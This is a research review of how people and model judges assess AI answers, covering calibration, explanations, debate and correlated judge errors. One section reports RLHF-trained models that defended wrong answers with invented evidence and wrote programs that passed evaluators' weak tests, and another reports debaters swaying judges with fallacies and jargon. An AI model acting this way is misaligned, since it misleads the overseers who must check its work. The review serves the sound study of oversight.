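Participants rated how helpful an explanation was only after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer. This finding therefore doesn't show that making an explanation more helpful would make people miss more errors.

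Ratings can also be a poor guide to which kind of explanation works best. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that people considered R1's full reasoning harder to follow and more demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards. In the exam study, people were also least likely to rate the full reasoning helpful, yet the group that saw it tied for the highest accuracy.

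### Flaws planted in the reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested more directly whether people notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a situation, then a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, along with the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

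| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of participants noticed a contradiction or an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing step. Even 39% may be an overestimate, because 15.5% of people reported an error when there wasn't one.

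Bad reasoning seems to have reduced trust in the system only when people noticed a flaw in it. Those who noticed gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the flaw gave 3.12, almost the same as people who had read intact reasoning, and their agreement with the verdict was also close to that group's, at 4.08. This was not blind trust, since even intact reasoning scored below the middle of the trust scale.

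The researchers could assign people to see flawed reasoning, but they couldn't control who noticed the flaw, so the causation may partly run the other way. Someone who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less carefully, and someone who disliked the verdict may have been quicker to call the reasoning flawed.

A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning contained hedges such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with phrases such as "without doubt". Trust barely changed. These averages seem to include reasoning without errors, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as led people to miss real errors.

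Missing steps may matter most in practice because they are common. Park and colleagues looked for flaws in the ordinary reasoning of six models and found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of it. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because people often leave out steps they consider obvious. The same models also had the most trouble with missing steps when asked to find the planted flaws.

### Longer explanations and more honest wording

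Participants in these two studies judged answers or reasoning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues instead asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from one of three older models. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' own token-based confidence, which they hadn't shown to participants.

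| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people. People also greatly overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. But the researchers had picked questions spread roughly evenly across all levels of model confidence, and the two models answered only about half of them correctly. Participants may have been used to more accurate chatbots, so their high estimates weren't necessarily careless.

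Another 179 of the 301 participants saw explanations of different lengths. The shortest was a single statement of how confident the model was, with a median of 9 words. Depending on the model, the middle version had a median of 24 to 34 words and the longest had 64 to 115. People's confidence in the AI's answers rose with each increase in length, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.57 with the shortest explanation and 0.54 with the longest. This resembles Oskamp's result, except that these participants became surer of an AI's answers rather than their own conclusions.

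People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". The researchers had varied this wording regardless of the model's confidence. They then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a chatbot that sounds as sure as its probabilities warrant. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

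But the matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the necessary knowledge, and participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI would have been right 39% of the time. Someone who knows only that an answer is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three is right. They could use that knowledge to decide when to ask an expert, but participants in this experiment couldn't ask one.

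### Surer of their own verdict

In a controlled experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Explanations made them more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and more confident in their answers.

In an earlier part of the study, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answer in only 3. Some said they were surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, another example of people giving too much weight to overlapping evidence.

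On their first attempt, participants accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, and its right answer in 33 cases, with an average confidence of 5.97. The samples are small, but participants showed no sign of feeling less sure when they had been misled.

### Training models on human approval

If people approve of convincing explanations for wrong answers, training a model on their approval might teach it to write more such explanations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer about a story of around 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program.

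The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model based either on general human preferences or on judgments of similar answers.

| Training | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
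| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but those outputs were hardly more accurate. The story model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The other model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

Evaluators also became more confident that wrong outputs were right, but the payments make this result hard to interpret. For programs, an evaluator who claimed 100% confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. Claiming 75% earned $4 or $2, and answering "50%" always earned $2. Somebody with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain and only $2 by admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "50%", and they warn that the confidence figures aren't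 true probabilities.

The training itself had more serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The story model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

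Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model learned little, so the full story was important.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human evaluators often lack the full context too. The new test also covered only one of the three kinds of training and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The original evaluations still show that training can make wrong answers much more convincing to people with little time to check them. But they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the training process has enough information to reward right answers.

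### When the explanation is easy to check

An explanation can reduce false trust if checking it is much easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

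On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Tracing a route to see whether it breaks through a wall is far quicker than solving a maze that size. The route made no clear difference on mazes with 10 or 25 squares per side, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the 25-square mazes too.

In further experiments, explanations reduced false trust more when they were easier to check. Routes written out as "left, up, right, up" are harder to check than highlighted ones because people have to trace them through the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. These results support the general account and suggest that people often accept wrong answers because checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

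The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a mistake that anyone could see. In an exam problem, finding the faulty step may take as much knowledge as solving the problem.

Sources can make factual answers easier to check. In the ChatGPT study by Kim and colleagues, participants who checked sources gave the right answer in 7 cases where ChatGPT was wrong. In another 4 cases, they still accepted its wrong answer after checking.

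Explanations can also raise accuracy and confidence together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. But if the model was usually right, the volunteers could have improved simply by following it.

Changing how the reasoning looks may matter less than making it easy to check. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people a model's reasoning as plain text, as expandable blocks and as a timeline. Participants found the visual displays easier to use, but they judged the model's answers correctly about equally often with all three, in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with blocks and 16 with the timeline. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 with text and blocks, and 4 with the timeline. The questions were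 so easy that no display could have improved accuracy much, so we can't tell from this study whether a better display would help people find mistakes in harder problems.

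## How can evaluators be tested and improved?

An aid can make evaluators more confident without making them more accurate, so it's worth testing one before giving it to everyone who reviews AI answers. The test needs a set of AI answers already marked right or wrong. Researchers randomly assign reviewers to judge answers with or without the aid, and both groups get the same kind of answers. For each answer, the reviewer gives a verdict and the probability that the verdict is right. The set should include plenty of wrong answers, because otherwise an aid that only makes people accept more answers will look helpful.

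Here is an invented result. For simplicity, all the reviewers in a group are equally confident in every verdict:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 70% | 72% | 2 points | 0.210 |
| With the aid | 71% | 84% | 13 points | 0.223 |

The aid made the verdicts slightly more accurate but the probabilities worse. That is a small improvement if nobody uses the probabilities, but reviewers often use their confidence to decide whether to stop checking or ask an expert.

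Suppose an expert check costs $10 and an undetected mistake costs $50, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. Without the aid, reviewers think each verdict has a 28% chance of being wrong, so they send every item to the expert, at $10 each. With the aid, they put the chance at 16% and send nothing. The real chance is 29%, so mistakes cost an average of $14.50 per item. The aided reviewers therefore cost more per item, even though their verdicts are more accurate.

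The aid may still be worth keeping if the organisation knows about the overconfidence, because it can then treat "84%" as 71%. This correction improves the Brier score to 0.206, which is better than without the aid, and the expert gets the items again. As with calibration training, the correction may not suit easier or harder items.

Small tests detect changes in confidence much more easily than changes in accuracy. Researchers would need about 33,000 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point rise in accuracy. About 45 in each group would be enough for the 12-point rise in confidence, if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. So when a small study finds that confidence rose and accuracy did not change significantly, accuracy may still have improved a little.

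If reviewers can refer items to an expert in their job, they should be able to do so in the test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people withheld far fewer answers when AI advice was available, even though they were still free to do so. It also matters whether the test records reviewers' confidence in themselves or in the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who asked for or received AI advice became less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI.

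### When the answer key may be wrong

The measured benefit of an aid also depends on who decided which answers were correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI classifier. The classifier raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as measured against the labels in the X-rays' public dataset.

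But the classifier had learned from other X-rays in the same collection, so it may have learned the collection's mistakes, and a student who copied one would count as correct. The researchers therefore asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the X-rays independently. This panel considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the classifier raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

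The smaller gain shows why the answer key should come from people or records that had no part in training the AI. It doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong, because the panel's members often disagreed with each other and a test with 27 images is less sensitive than one with 50.

### Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's

A reviewer's agreement with an AI is stronger evidence that the answer is right if she reached her verdict independently. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If she answers before seeing the AI's answer, they will agree on 62% of the questions, and the shared answer will be right about 90% of the time. If she sends the other 38% to an expert who is always right, 6% of the final answers will be wrong. If she sees the AI's answer first and follows it, 20% of the answers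 will be wrong, and because they always agree, she won't know which questions to send to the expert.

When people answer before getting help, researchers can also measure what each piece of help changes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer each time they were shown something new, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

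| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy improved with the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which didn't make them any more accurate. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from considering the same puzzle for a third time, as in Oskamp's study.

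Everyone in this experiment answered first, so it can't show whether answering first helps. Answering first may do harm, because people can become attached to a wrong answer. For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that participants would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. That helps only if they tend to be more confident when they are right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends that accountants record their own estimate and confidence before they see a model's output, but leaves open how this affects their reliance on the model.

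An AI's suggestions can still influence people who answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts based their final estimates on both their own earlier estimates and the AI's suggestions, giving slightly more weight to their own. The suggestions influenced them whether or not following the AI improved the estimate, and the influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

Another way to slow people down is to have them examine the assumptions in an AI's proposal. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that this reduced overreliance on AI plans without making the task more demanding. But people who changed their minds more often weren't always more accurate, so a test shouldn't count a changed verdict as a success in itself.

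### Letting two AIs argue

In an AI debate, one AI argues for each answer, so reviewers don't have to think of reasons against their own answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debates with one-sided advice. Each person answered one question about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology and gave their confidence, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and advisers.

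| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided advice (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |

One-sided advice made people much more confident but no more accurate. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points and confidence by 10. If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, overconfidence rose from 6 to 25 points with one-sided advice and fell from 17 to 10 with debate. These overconfidence figures are rough, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", and someone guessing might have chosen 0 rather than 50.

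The debate group also had more room to improve because it started below 50%. Most of its gain came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern among 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and improved the Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231. With one-sided advice, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% and the Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. People were still overconfident after a debate, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

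In both experiments, the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real chatbots are usually right more often than that, so debate was compared with a weak alternative. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. Everyone first stated a probability, then discussed the question with an older OpenAI model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half also read arguments for both answers before the discussion.

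Those who read both arguments were 73% accurate and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75%. Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but gave them a worse Brier score overall (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group did better because they trusted the model more, and it was usually right. (The scores must be on Brier's original scale, because on the scale used here for right-or-wrong answers, even 100% confidence in every answer would score about 0.27 at 73% accuracy.) Whether arguments on both sides make people's confidence more accurate may therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong.

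Debate also gives skilled arguers a chance to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side used tricks such as jargon, fallacies or sheer length, the share of people who chose that side rose by 8.6 percentage points. People were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

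The two studies from 2026 differ on whether more confident judges are more accurate after a debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 61% among all judges who had read a debate and 75% among those whose confidence was at least 85. Liu and colleagues found that more confident judges were no more accurate. Even 75% is low for judges that confident, so an organisation should test its own reviewers before letting the confident ones skip further checks.

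### Twenty minutes of research

Evaluators can also check an AI's answer themselves. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They stated a probability, saw the AI's answer, revised the probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final probability. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time.

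Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, and on average they gave the correct answer a higher probability after the research. But people who had already seen an answer seem to have treated any fact that supported part of it as support for the whole answer. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent this.

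Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which the AI had written to help people check its answer. They were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten more people did the research without AI help and were also 73% accurate. That group is very small, but the result is a reason to test AI help against no help.

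### Feedback on items with known answers

The case for giving feedback to reviewers of AI output comes mostly from other fields, such as weather forecasting and medical training. The closest evidence from people using AI is indirect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which people with better-calibrated confidence in themselves made more sensible decisions about when to rely on AI.

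An organisation could easily check reviewers' calibration by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work and showing them how often they were right at each level of confidence. It should report results for right and wrong AI answers separately, so that a reviewer who accepts everything doesn't appear skilled.

Reviewers would also need to judge a fair number of items before the feedback was reliable. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who says "90%" ten times has about a one-in-four chance of making two or more mistakes. If she then lowers her confidence, the feedback will have made her calibration worse.

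### Showing the model's own probabilities

People could rely on an AI more selectively if they knew how sure it was. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two further experiments on AI users, one with visual puzzles and the other with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right 60% of the time in both experiments.

| Help given | Accuracy, puzzles | Accuracy, logic |
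|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | within 53.5–60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | within 53.5–60.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw the probabilities had the highest accuracy, but no kind of extra help was significantly better than the answer alone. On the logic questions, the probabilities didn't help, while the AI's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. People who read an explanation accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Perhaps the explanations helped because people can check a logical argument line by line, as they could check the highlighted routes through mazes.

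The experiments are a poor test of calibrated confidence, because the researchers did not show that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and chose items that would make it wrong 40% of the time. An AI that was calibrated on ordinary items could easily have been overconfident on these. The researchers also recorded how much people trusted and understood the help rather than how sure they were of each answer, so the experiments can't show whether people's own calibration improved.

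The puzzle probabilities did contain useful information. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when the probabilities of its top two options were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have been right 69.5% of the time. The researchers devised this rule after collecting the data, so it might do worse on new puzzles. But the result suggests that software may use probabilities better than people do.

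### Models as evaluators

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers because human judging is slow and expensive. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a badly calibrated judge can distort model rankings, and that using the judge's confidence to choose data may select the wrong data.

In one test of this ability, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six open models rate each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage in the normal chat format, their average Brier score was 0.55 (lower is better). A judge who said "25%" every time would have scored 0.19. The probability the models gave to the word "true" scored 0.30, which was better than their stated confidence but still worse than a constant 25%. A judge that approves of nearly everything would score better on a test where most answers were right.

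Extra arguments can make model judges more or less accurate. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models, all now outdated. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. One-sided advice also reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Length alone may sway model judges too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured longer responses even when the extra text did not improve quality.

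Model judges that see each other's verdicts tend to move toward the majority. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. Copies in the minority changed their verdict 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Outnumbered copies changed their verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% against 18%). The researchers had instructed some copies to start from a false belief, so wrong copies may have kept their verdicts partly because they were following instructions.

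Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better. Outnumbered judges on these panels gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### When judges share mistakes

Even judges that never see each other's verdicts can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted ones. The researchers then applied the formula for the effective number of sources, with judges in place of cues. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

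Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes coincided more often. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They come from different companies, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, a verdict they agree on will be right more than 99% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it will be right only about 95% of the time, because when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong in about 60% of cases instead of 8%. Their agreement then justifies only a little more confidence than a single verdict.

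*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even larger loss in a panel of nine models, which was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the models saw a contradiction where the answer key had none. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the key, which is another reason to have people check the items on which every judge disagrees with it.

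Adding weaker judges can make a panel's verdicts more independent without making the panel much more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six strong ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. When they applied such a procedure to eight other datasets, it chose a simple majority vote every time. The trusted examples may therefore be more useful for deciding how much to trust a majority than for choosing a voting method.
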